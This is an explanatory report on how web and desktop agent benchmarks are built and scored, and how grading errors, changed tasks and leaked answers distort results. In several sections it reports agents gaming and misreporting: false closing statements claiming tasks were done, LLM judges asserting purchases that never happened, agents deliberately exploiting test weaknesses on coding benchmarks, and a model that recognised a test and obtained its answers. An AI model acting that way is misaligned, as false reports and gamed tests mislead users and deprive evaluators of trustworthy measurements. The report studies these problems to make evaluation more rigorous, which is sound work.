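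Copying a modern website takes a lot of work, so benchmarks that use copies include only a few sites. An agent could learn the layout of one shopping site very well and still get stuck on an airline's booking calendar.

### The live web

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, where they had to deal with pop-ups, advertisements and pages that changed from day to day. It excluded sites and tasks that require a login, as well as sites that use CAPTCHAs. This avoids harm but also leaves out much of what a person would want an agent to do, such as paying for something.

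WebVoyager has 643 tasks. The researchers adapted some from Mind2Web, used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more from these examples, and checked the results by hand. They considered the answer complete and stable for only 22.3% of the tasks. The other tasks have answers that change, such as current ticket prices, or too many acceptable answers to list. Evaluators outside Amazon also can't query its database to check the result, so they need people or an LLM judge to examine each run.

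Hongliang He and colleagues used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, as the judge. It was given the task, the agent's final answer and screenshots from the run. Its verdicts matched people's on 75.3% of 300 runs when it was given only the last screenshot, and on 85.3% when it was given all of them. The measured success rate also depended on which model was the judge. For the agent that ran on GPT-4o, the rate was 55.5% with GPT-4V as the judge, 54.9% with Claude 3 Opus and 64.1% with GPT-4o. Each of the three judges gave its highest score to the agent that ran on the same model as the judge.

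In the WebVoyager paper, human evaluators judged that the agent completed 59.1% of the benchmark's tasks. About a year later, OpenAI reported that Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, completed 87%, and described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple. The same model scored 58.1% on WebArena.

Xue and colleagues tested how simple the WebVoyager tasks were with an agent that hardly used the websites. It wrote one query for Google Search, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. A high WebVoyager score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can operate a website, since about half the tasks need little more than a search engine.

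### How Online-Mind2Web was built

Xue and colleagues wanted tasks that real people might ask for, on many more websites. They started with Mind2Web because crowd workers had proposed its tasks, and drew 650 at random. Less than two years after the dataset's release, 47% of the sampled tasks were impossible to carry out or had recorded solutions that no longer worked, because sites had changed their structure or dropped features the tasks relied on.

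The final benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites:

| Source | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Original Mind2Web tasks, chosen to be as different as possible | 167 |
| Rewritten Mind2Web tasks | 24 |
| Mind2Web-Live, an earlier live version | 34 |
| New tasks on popular websites | 75 |

The team excluded vague tasks and sites with strong bot protection. The remaining tasks include estimating the federal income tax on $158,500 for a single person in a particular ZIP code and making a meme with a frog in the background. The team recorded how many steps a person needed for each task, to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

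When a task stops working, the maintainers plan to replace it with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but two agents tested a year apart may face slightly different tasks. A website redesign can also make a task easier or harder, even if the task's wording stays the same.

Each agent starts on the named website and is told not to use Google Search, except for the simple search agent, which can only search. That agent completed 22% of 100 tasks from the new benchmark, down from 51%. The drop is much larger than the margin of error, which is 8 to 10 points for each result because the samples are small.

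Operator's success rate on the new tasks was 61.3%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Both results are from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the agent. The new tasks were harder to solve by searching, which probably explains much of the gap. But the two tests also had different rules and were run by different groups, so the gap doesn't measure task difficulty alone.

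Browser Use, an open-source agent, had an even larger drop, from close to 90% on WebVoyager to 30.0%. WebVoyager's automatic judge scored the earlier result, and people scored the new one. SeeAct, a simpler agent from early 2024, scored 30.7%, so a year of apparent progress on WebVoyager had not made Browser Use any better on these tasks.

The agents did not all have the same step budget. To save money, Xue and colleagues stopped the open-source agents SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps, and Claude 3.7 after 50. Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots. On tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some hard tasks took it up to 44 minutes. Some of its lead may come from being allowed more steps. But the agents took more steps on tasks they failed, often because they repeated the same action, so a larger budget would not have fixed every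 failure.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. Xue and colleagues built an LLM judge, WebJudge, for quicker testing. One task in the benchmark is to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car site KBB and sort them by highest price.

1. WebJudge lists the requirements that the task states: used Mercedes-Benz cars, model years 2004 to 2012, highest price first. Its instructions forbid it to add any others.
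2. It describes each screenshot and rates its importance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots with a rating of 3 or more go on to the last step, because a long run can produce more images than the model can handle well.
3. It reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's list of actions, and labels the run a success or a failure.

The last step has strict instructions about filters. If the task is to find products under $50 and the agent sets the limit at $25, the run fails because the results leave out products the user wanted. On the Mercedes task, Operator failed because it set the year filter too broadly, from 2001 to 2012, even though the page would have shown plenty of suitable cars in the right order. Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors.

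WebJudge works best with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. On average over six agents, its verdicts then agreed with people's on 85.7% of runs.

| Agent (2025) | Success rate, people | Success rate, WebJudge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
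| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

An agreement rate of 85.7% is less impressive than it sounds when most runs fail. A judge that marked every SeeAct run as a failure without looking at it would agree with people 69.3% of the time.

WebJudge agrees with people more closely on the total number of successes than on individual runs, because its mistakes partly cancel out. It disagreed with people on about 49 of Operator's 300 runs but counted only 9 fewer successes. It must therefore have marked about 29 runs as failures that people marked as successes, and about 20 the other way round. That may be accurate enough for a leaderboard, but a developer who wants to know which tasks went wrong would be misled about one time in six.

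But the errors don't always cancel out. WebJudge scored every agent lower than people did, including Claude 3.7, which it scored 9 points lower. Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 was 5 points in the human scoring and 11 in WebJudge's.

Rating every screenshot from a long run takes many calls to a large model. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small open model to select the screenshots, so each run needs only two calls to the larger model. Agreement with human judgments rose slightly, to 87.0%.

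### Why the judge does not read the agent's closing statement

Agents usually end a run by telling the user what they did, but that report can be wrong. When the agent Browser Use was asked to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, on CarMax, it answered "Here are some Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood" and listed models, prices and mileages. The cars were in Wisconsin and California. In another run, it had to find the most recent jobs of a certain kind. It called the job it found the most recent, though it had never sorted the list by date.

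A statement like this repeats the user's requirements as if the agent had met them. The evidence against it may be a single line in one of fifty screenshots. A judge that relies on the statement will mark the run as successful, so the agent gets credit for a false claim that would also mislead a user.

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with WebVoyager's judge, which reads the agent's closing statement. When both used o4-mini, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 78.7% of runs, 7 points less than WebJudge. With GPT-4o, it agreed on 73.9%. The researchers found that false closing statements were a main reason it passed failed runs. There were probably other reasons, because it also receives every screenshot but no list of actions, and its agreement with people fell as runs got longer.

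The 85.3% agreement that He and colleagues measured for their judge didn't hold for newer agents and harder tasks. WebJudge's 85.7% could also change as agents learn to do longer tasks and make mistakes that are harder to spot.

The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which maintains the benchmark, now tells developers to leave out the agent's closing statement and all its other text, so WebJudge evaluates only actions and screenshots. When a task requires an answer, WebJudge therefore can't detect whether the agent gave the wrong one. For example, an agent might open the right page on Qatar Airways' site but tell the user the wrong baggage allowance.

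### Checking the state of a desktop

On a desktop, an evaluator can inspect the computer after the run instead of judging the run itself. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, an email program and a free office suite, and 101 of the tasks need more than one.

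In one task, the agent has to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in Chrome. (Cookies are small records that let a website recognise a visitor.) The test has four stages:

1. The harness starts a virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer, from a saved copy and sets up the starting state.
2. The agent works with the mouse and keyboard until it declares the task done or impossible, or uses up its step budget.
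3. A function called a getter retrieves Chrome's cookies from the virtual machine.
4. A second function, the evaluator, looks for cookies from Amazon. The task succeeds if there are none.

The check gives the same result whether the agent used Chrome's settings menu or a command. A false statement from the agent when it finishes doesn't affect the score. Other checks compare a finished spreadsheet with a correct copy or read a program's settings file. If the right answer changes over time, such as a paper's citation count, the check looks up the current value.

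Writing such checks is slow. The benchmark has 134 evaluator functions, and each task's check took about two hours to write and test. The whole project took nine people about 1,800 hours.

A state check also tests only the conditions its author thought to include. If it tests only whether Amazon's cookies are gone, an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass, and the user would have to log in again everywhere. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed OSWorld, found this problem in a real task. A user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The check tests only whether the zoom level has gone down from 260%, so an agent that shrinks the page to an unreadable 10% passes.

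Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, often because the program lacks the feature the user wants, and the agent gets full marks for saying so. An agent that called every task impossible would therefore score 8.1%. In the first tests, in 2024, only 5 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored higher than that, and the best, using GPT-4, scored 12.24%.

### The repaired version

Websites used in the OSWorld benchmark changed, and people running it kept finding that its checks rejected correct work. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld spent about two months working on some 300 reported problems. The group released the repaired version in July 2025.

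One faulty task asked the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once also changes the empty line, while selecting them one at a time doesn't. Both methods do what the user asked, but the check accepted only one. Another task asked for a custom background in VS Code, a code editor. This had been marked as impossible because VS Code has no such setting, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

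XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checks and edited instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI, however, found that the release changed most of the instructions, and that about another 10% changed in the following months. Scores from before and after July 2025 are therefore not strictly comparable. If the repairs made impossible tasks possible, part of the rise in scores did not come from better agents.

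XLANG Lab also began to run agents itself for an official leaderboard. Developers' own tests had differed in ways that affected the results. For example, OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) says that OpenAI moved the bar of program icons from the left of the screen to the right because this improved performance. OpenAI's model scored 38.1% in the company's own test in January 2025, and a preview version of the model scored 31.3% in XLANG Lab's run that July. The tasks had changed in between, so the position of the icons can't explain the whole difference.

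### From 12% to 90%

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the maintainers' results up to 7 August 2026. The first row of the table below comes from the original benchmark and the others from the repaired one. A "system" is a harness that organises one or more models into a fixed workflow, often with one model to plan and another to find where to click.

| Date | Agent | Type | Step budget | Success rate |
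|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | Model | 15 | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Model | 50 | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | System | 150 | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 100 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts per task | System | 100 | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Model | 100 | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | System | 100 | 90.2% |
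| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Model | 100 | 86.0% |

Some of the improvement over this period came from larger step budgets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But even with 15 steps, the same number GPT-4 had, it scored more than three times as high as GPT-4. GPT-4 also had the advantage of reading a text description of the screen, including the position of each element. In the same first tests, the best model that worked from screenshots alone scored 5.8%.

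Allowing more steps doesn't help every agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8% with a limit of 50 steps and 35.6% with a limit of 100, so it was probably stuck on most of the tasks it hadn't finished by step 50.

Claude Fable 5 and Intelligence-Indeed Agent are about 15 tasks apart out of about 360. Each result comes from a single run, and with this many tasks the margin of error is 3 to 4 percentage points either way. Intelligence-Indeed Agent could also run code, while Claude Fable 5 had no separate way to do so. By Epoch AI's count, an agent can do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone and can replace much of the clicking with code in another 30%. A higher score may therefore come from better programming rather than better use of the screen.

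People completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original study. Agent S3 was the first on the official list to pass that figure, by a fraction of a point, but this doesn't show that agents had become better than people. The human testers were computer science students who hadn't used the programs before. They also worked on the original tasks, and nobody on the official list repeated the human test after the repairs. Faulty checks may have rejected some of their correct work, as with the line spacing. An experienced user of these programs might well score above 72.4% on the repaired version.

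The tasks are also short, with a median time of under two minutes for the students. An agent that completes 86% of them can handle many small jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document, but the score doesn't show that it could do an afternoon's office work. In June 2026 XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark of 108 much longer tasks.

The August list has no later results, and it predates the models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in October and November 2026, so 86.0% and 90.2% may no longer be the best that agents can do.

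### Judge or state check?

A judge's main advantage is that nobody has to predict how an agent will solve a task. A judge that could see the new background on the screen would probably have handled the VS Code extension correctly, whereas the state check had to be repaired. A judge also works on websites that the evaluator doesn't control. Only the company that runs the concert hall's hire site from the first section can look up an agent's booking, but a judge can read the confirmation page.

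A state check always gives the same result for the same final state, and it takes almost no compute to run. It also catches an agent that claims to have saved a file but hasn't. However, if the check wrongly grades one approach to a task, it does so for every agent that takes that approach, and repeating the test won't reveal the error.

The choice of judge can change an agent's measured success rate. Xue and colleagues compared judgments of the same Claude 3.7 runs on WebArena. People passed 55.1% of the runs, while the benchmark's own checks passed 30.8%. WebJudge passed 52.6% when it ran on GPT-4o but only 33.3% when it ran on o4-mini, the model that had agreed best with people on Online-Mind2Web. Comparing two success rates from a judge therefore requires knowing which model the judge ran on, as well as which agent it judged.

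## How often is the score itself wrong?

Scoring errors lower a score when a check rejects correct work or a broken task makes success impossible. They raise it when a check accepts unfinished work, or when an agent passes by a shortcut the benchmark's designers never intended or finds the answers online. Some of these errors cancel out in the total, as WebJudge's partly did, so a study of only one kind can't show how far off a score is.

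### Correct work marked as a failure

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. It sorted the trajectories into genuine failures, evaluator errors (the agent did the task, but the check rejected it), broken tasks (nobody could have completed them as set up) and unclear cases.

VisualWebArena is a counterpart to WebArena, with tasks that depend on images. WorkArena consists of office tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for business software.

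| Benchmark | Failures examined | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In total, 15.3% of the failures were wrongly marked, 10.7% because of the evaluator and 4.7% because of broken tasks. The 95% interval for the total runs from 10% to 22%. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Even if 10% of WorkArena's failures were wrongly marked, a sample of 24 failures would include no wrongly marked ones about 8% of the time.

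In one WebArena run, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the check marked the answer wrong. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The OSWorld runs used the repaired version of the benchmark, so two months of repairs had not removed all such faults.

The AssistantBench cases are more debatable. In one, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. Dong and colleagues count this as a broken task. That is fair if the score should measure only the agent's ability, but the user still wouldn't have a restaurant.

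Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, judged all 150 runs. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. On those 104 runs, the share of failures judged to be wrongly marked ranged from 7.7% (Claude Sonnet) to 20.2% (one of the human groups). The 15.3% is therefore a rough estimate, and its margin of error doesn't account for this disagreement.

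Of the 150 failures, 122 were genuine. The most common fault, in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. For example, one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times even though the page kept showing that there were no results.

### What this would do to a score of 20% or 80%

If a share *e* of an agent's failures are evaluator errors, its corrected score is

corrected score = *s* + *e*(1 − *s*)

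where *s* is the reported score. With *e* = 0.107, a reported score of 20% becomes 28.5%, and a reported score of 80% becomes 82.1%. The correction is four times larger for the weaker agent because it has four times as many failures. Removing the broken tasks from the total as well would give 29.6% and 82.9%.

This calculation assumes that the same share of failures is wrongly marked at every level of ability, which is unlikely. As agents improve, genuine failures become rarer, but faulty checks can still mark correct work as failed. If an agent could do every task, all its recorded failures would be marking errors. The correction of 2.1 points may therefore be too small for a strong agent.

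More importantly, Dong and colleagues looked only at failures. Their audit can't show how many passes were undeserved, so it can't show whether the scores were too low overall. If a share *f* of passes are false, they cancel out the evaluator errors when

*f* = *e*(1 − *s*) / *s*

For false passes to offset false failures, 43% of passes would have to be false at a reported score of 20%, but only 2.7% at 80% and 1.2% at 90%. A low score is therefore probably too low, but a few false passes can make a high score too high. Because the best agents now score near 90% on OSWorld-Verified, an audit of passes would be more useful than another audit of failures.

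### Fixed rules compared with experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) examined both passes and failures. Experts judged whether each of 1,302 trajectories, from agents built on four models and run on five web benchmarks, had succeeded. The paper compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own fixed rules.

The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, one question asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" fails, because the rule accepts only the words "Acadia National Park".

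The table gives the GPT-4o agent's success rate according to the experts, the rules and an LLM judge. WorkArena++ is a harder version of WorkArena.

| Benchmark | Experts | Fixed rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 35.9% | 17.4% | 47.8% |
| WorkArena++ | 18.4% | 4.6% | 11.5% |

On WebArena, the rules gave GPT-4o a score 16.7 points lower than the experts did. The rules also passed some failed runs, so this is a net figure. Across all four agents, the experts rejected 21% of the WebArena runs that the rules had passed. If that rate also held for GPT-4o alone, the rules marked successful runs worth about 22 points as failures and failed runs worth about 5 points as successes.

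The errors differ between agents, so adding a fixed correction to every score wouldn't solve the problem. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model, beat GPT-4o by 29.5% to 25.6% when graded by the rules, but trailed it by 33.3% to 42.3% when graded by the experts.

LLM judges mostly made the opposite mistake: they passed runs that had failed. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and each was wrong about at least 30% of the runs it passed. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge passed the run and stated that the agent had bought it.

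The experts' judgments are imperfect too. A second expert who judged the GPT-4o runs on WebArena agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Dong and colleagues also drew their 93 web runs from this collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence that web benchmarks mark correct work as wrong.

### Passes that the agent did not earn

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of a false pass on WebArena. The task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent passed after answering 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. The paper estimates that such errors raised WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. It also found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks on OSWorld were broken, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

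The largest audits of passing runs mainly cover coding and scientific work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs for evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited a weakness in the test. The table shows the results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks.

| Model | Share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
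|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it involved a violation, so the share of individual runs with violations could be lower. The models were also tested under different conditions, which may explain some of the changes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, the rates for most of the same companies' models were far lower, between 1% and 13%. A false-pass rate from one benchmark or model generation is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

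In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) define score inflation as an agent's score with a shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and found evidence of shortcuts in 67% of the runs on Frontier Science, a benchmark from OpenAI. Where they could compare the two scores, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, so in the worst cases the shortcut accounted for the whole score. These comparisons cover cases where someone had already found a shortcut, so they don't show a benchmark's average inflation.

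Neither study shows how often an agent that clicks through websites or desktop programs gets a false pass. The best evidence is still the comparison by Lù and colleagues, but the agents in it are now well behind the leading ones.

### Operator at 87% and at 68.6%

Differences in how developers run a benchmark can change a score even if every verdict is defensible. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found that developers had run them in very different ways. More than 75 tasks had fixed dates that had since passed. Some developers moved the dates forward without saying how far, and a later date can require more clicks through a booking calendar.

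Developers also removed or changed some tasks. Browser Use's developers removed 55 as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues consider many of these difficult but possible. The developers of Skyvern, another web agent, changed a request for a cookie recipe with five stars to one with at least 4.5, which is much easier to find.

One-sided checking also raised Browser Use's score. An automatic judge graded each run, and people then reviewed only those it had labelled "failure" or "unknown". Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures. The judge marks 7 successes as failures and 3 failures as successes, for a score of 66. If people then correctly review only the runs marked as failures, they restore the 7 successes but leave the 3 false passes, so the score rises to 73, which is 3 points too high.

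Akkil and colleagues wrote a standard procedure to prevent such differences:

- Each task names the website that the agent must use. An agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails.
- A script sets the dates relative to the day of the test, such as 20 days ahead.
- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a website that the task needs.
- The agent may retry after an outside problem, such as a site outage, but not after its own mistake or a bug in its software.
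- Two people grade each run using written criteria. They agreed on 95.9% of the verdicts.

The team also replaced tasks that barely needed a browser, such as finding the world record for the 100 metres. OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the new version's 535 tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

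The 18.4-point gap doesn't measure how wrong OpenAI's figure was, because the tasks had changed too. The easy tasks made up about 15% of the original set. Even if Operator had completed all of them, a score of 87% would imply about 85% on the others, so removing the easy tasks explains at most about 2 points. Harder replacements, the rule about websites and stricter grading could each explain some of the rest. OpenAI did not disclose how many tasks it left out or how it graded the runs, so nobody outside the company can separate these effects. Emergence AI, where most of the team work, also makes a web agent.

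### How answers leak

Researchers publish benchmark questions and answers so that others can repeat their tests. Copies then spread to sites that host datasets and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and people quote individual questions in papers and forums. Exam questions also appear on study sites. An agent that searches for a question's wording may find the answer without looking for a benchmark.

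In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of leak by what the agent finds: links to the benchmark, the text or source of the question without the answer, or the question and answer together. They ran Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions.

Finding leaked material consistently helped the agent only when it included the full answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the question and answer together for about 24% of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found them and 79% of the time just after. The effect on the overall score was much smaller. The agent scored 87.3% on the whole set and about 85% on the questions for which it didn't find both.

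Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions for which no link to a benchmark appeared, a gap that matches their estimate. But the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found a full answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can have added at most 2 points to its score.

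An agent can find many leaked answers without gaining many points from them. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much.

### Blocklists and rescoring

A blocklist is a set of rules that stops an agent from reaching known copies of a benchmark. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies one to both of the agent's tools. The fetch tool refuses pages on sites known to host benchmarks and any address that contains a benchmark's name. The search tool applies the same rules to the agent's queries and removes matching results.

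Pang and colleagues tested five open-weight models on BrowseComp with and without these protections. They identified the runs in which the agent had reached leaked material, then compared accuracy on those questions before and after blocking that material.

| Model | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those questions, before → after | Overall accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
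| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

The loss in overall accuracy is roughly the share of runs with a leak multiplied by the fall in accuracy on those questions. For Agents-A1, this is 0.112 × 45.1, or about 5.1 points. This moved it from above Glasseeker-9B, the team's own model, to below it (58.3% against 61.6%). The other four lost between 0.1 and 2.7 points.

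A blocklist covers only known copies, so developers also search the trajectories afterwards for leaks. They can then mark an affected answer as wrong or rerun the question with the leak blocked. Anthropic did both when it corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. An improved detector had flagged 11 more runs in the multi-agent test. Anthropic updated the blocklist and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions out of 1,266.

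If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%, but that would have been too strict, since the model could evidently answer most of these questions without the leak. For the test with a single agent, Anthropic did take the stricter approach and marked three flagged answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, lost more in its own test with several agents. It answered only 5 of its 11 flagged questions correctly again in a second run, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

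All these corrections are smaller than the statistical margin of error for a score of 87% on BrowseComp, which is nearly 2 points either way. But they cover only the cases that the earlier detector missed, so they don't show how much leaks affected the scores before any correction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* also reports that a model recognised a test and obtained its answers, so not all leaks are accidental.

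Blocking web pages doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. Pang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the BrowseComp questions with no access to the web or files, and it answered up to 28% of them correctly. They attribute this to broad knowledge, but the result alone doesn't rule out that the model saw some of the answers in training. Either way, an agent can start with a good guess and search only to confirm it. BrowseComp's answers are hard to find but easy to check, so starting with a good guess removes most of the difficulty.

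*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for browsing the live web, raises the same concern in its subtitle, "Are Search Agents Searching, or Just Verifying What They Already Know?" In the scores that Pang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp, 65.8% to 59.2%, but on LiveBrowseComp it scores 28.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scores 51.0%. GPT-5.2's larger drop could be due to a greater reliance on memory, but the scores come from separate reports, so differences in the harnesses could also explain it.

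### What a score report should disclose

Each of these errors is easier to detect or correct if the developer publishes certain details with the score:

- The version of the benchmark, and every task that the developer removed or reworded. Without this, a reader can't tell that one WebVoyager score leaves out 55 difficult tasks and another includes an easier cookie recipe. Live benchmarks need a test date too, since nearly half of the sampled Mind2Web tasks stopped working within two years.
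- The method of grading, with separate error rates for passes and failures. People should check a random sample of each. If they find that a share *f* of passes and a share *e* of failures are wrong, the corrected score is *s*(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *s*). Checking only failures produces the inflation in the Browser Use example.
- The conditions of the test, including the harness, the country, the rules for retries and any human help. Some developers count a CAPTCHA as a failure, while the Emergence procedure lets a person solve it.
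- The blocklist, the number of runs flagged for leaks, and whether the developer ran those questions again or marked them as wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, that choice was worth about 0.6 points.
- The score without web access. For GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, this would show that the model could answer up to 28% of the questions with no search at all.
- Complete trajectories, with screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of evaluator errors that GPT-5.5 found fell from 14 to 8, and Claude Sonnet's count fell from 10 to 6.

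Publishing trajectories openly makes a score easier to check, but it can also leak information to agents that later take the same test. Pang and colleagues found that some agents had accessed records of earlier agents' attempts at the same questions. Developers could avoid this by giving auditors access to trajectories on request instead, as Wang and colleagues recommend for the benchmark questions themselves.

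## How far does accuracy on the hardest questions fall below the overall figure?

An agent can fail most of a benchmark's hard tasks and still get a respectable overall score, even if there are no grading errors or leaked answers. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the 300 live-website tasks in Online-Mind2Web, but only about 43% of the hard ones. By mid-2026 the best agents did about as well on this benchmark's hard tasks as on the rest. But on a newer benchmark of professional work, agents that passed more than a fifth of all the tasks passed almost none of the hardest.

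### How the parts make up the whole

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each subset of tasks, weighted by the size of the subset:

overall accuracy = (*n*₁*a*₁ + *n*₂*a*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*a*ₖ) / *N*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of tasks in subset *i*, *aᵢ* is the agent's accuracy on them, and *N* is the total number of tasks. The formula works only if every task belongs to exactly one subset.

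Xue and colleagues sorted their 300 tasks by the number of steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to 5 steps, the 143 medium tasks took 6 to 10, and the 74 hard tasks took 11 or more. For Operator, the formula gives

(83 × 83.1% + 143 × 58.0% + 74 × 43.2%) / 300 = 61.3%

or 69 + 83 + 32 = 184 tasks.

Xue and colleagues report the overall and easy results. The 43% for hard tasks comes from *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%*, a post by TinyFish, which sells a competing agent. Subtracting the 69 easy and 32 hard successes from the total of 184 leaves 83 for medium tasks.

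TinyFish competes with Operator, so its figure for Operator needs checking against the original study. Xue and colleagues report that the average success rate of their six agents fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. The *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard lists the other five agents' results at each level. Combining these sources gives Operator about 58% on medium tasks and 43% on hard ones, which supports TinyFish's figure.

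Operator's accuracy on hard tasks was 18 points below its overall accuracy. But the overall figure includes the hard tasks, which pull it down. On the other 226 tasks Operator's success rate was 67.3%, or 24 points higher than on the hard ones. In general, if hard tasks make up a share *w* of the benchmark,

overall − hard = (1 − *w*) × (rest − hard)

so comparing hard tasks with the overall figure always makes the gap look smaller than comparing them with the remaining tasks. The larger the hard subset, the greater the difference between the two comparisons.

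### How much can an overall score hide?

The lowest possible accuracy on hard tasks occurs when every failure is a hard task. If the overall accuracy is *A*, the accuracy on hard tasks must be at least

1 − (1 − *A*) / *w*

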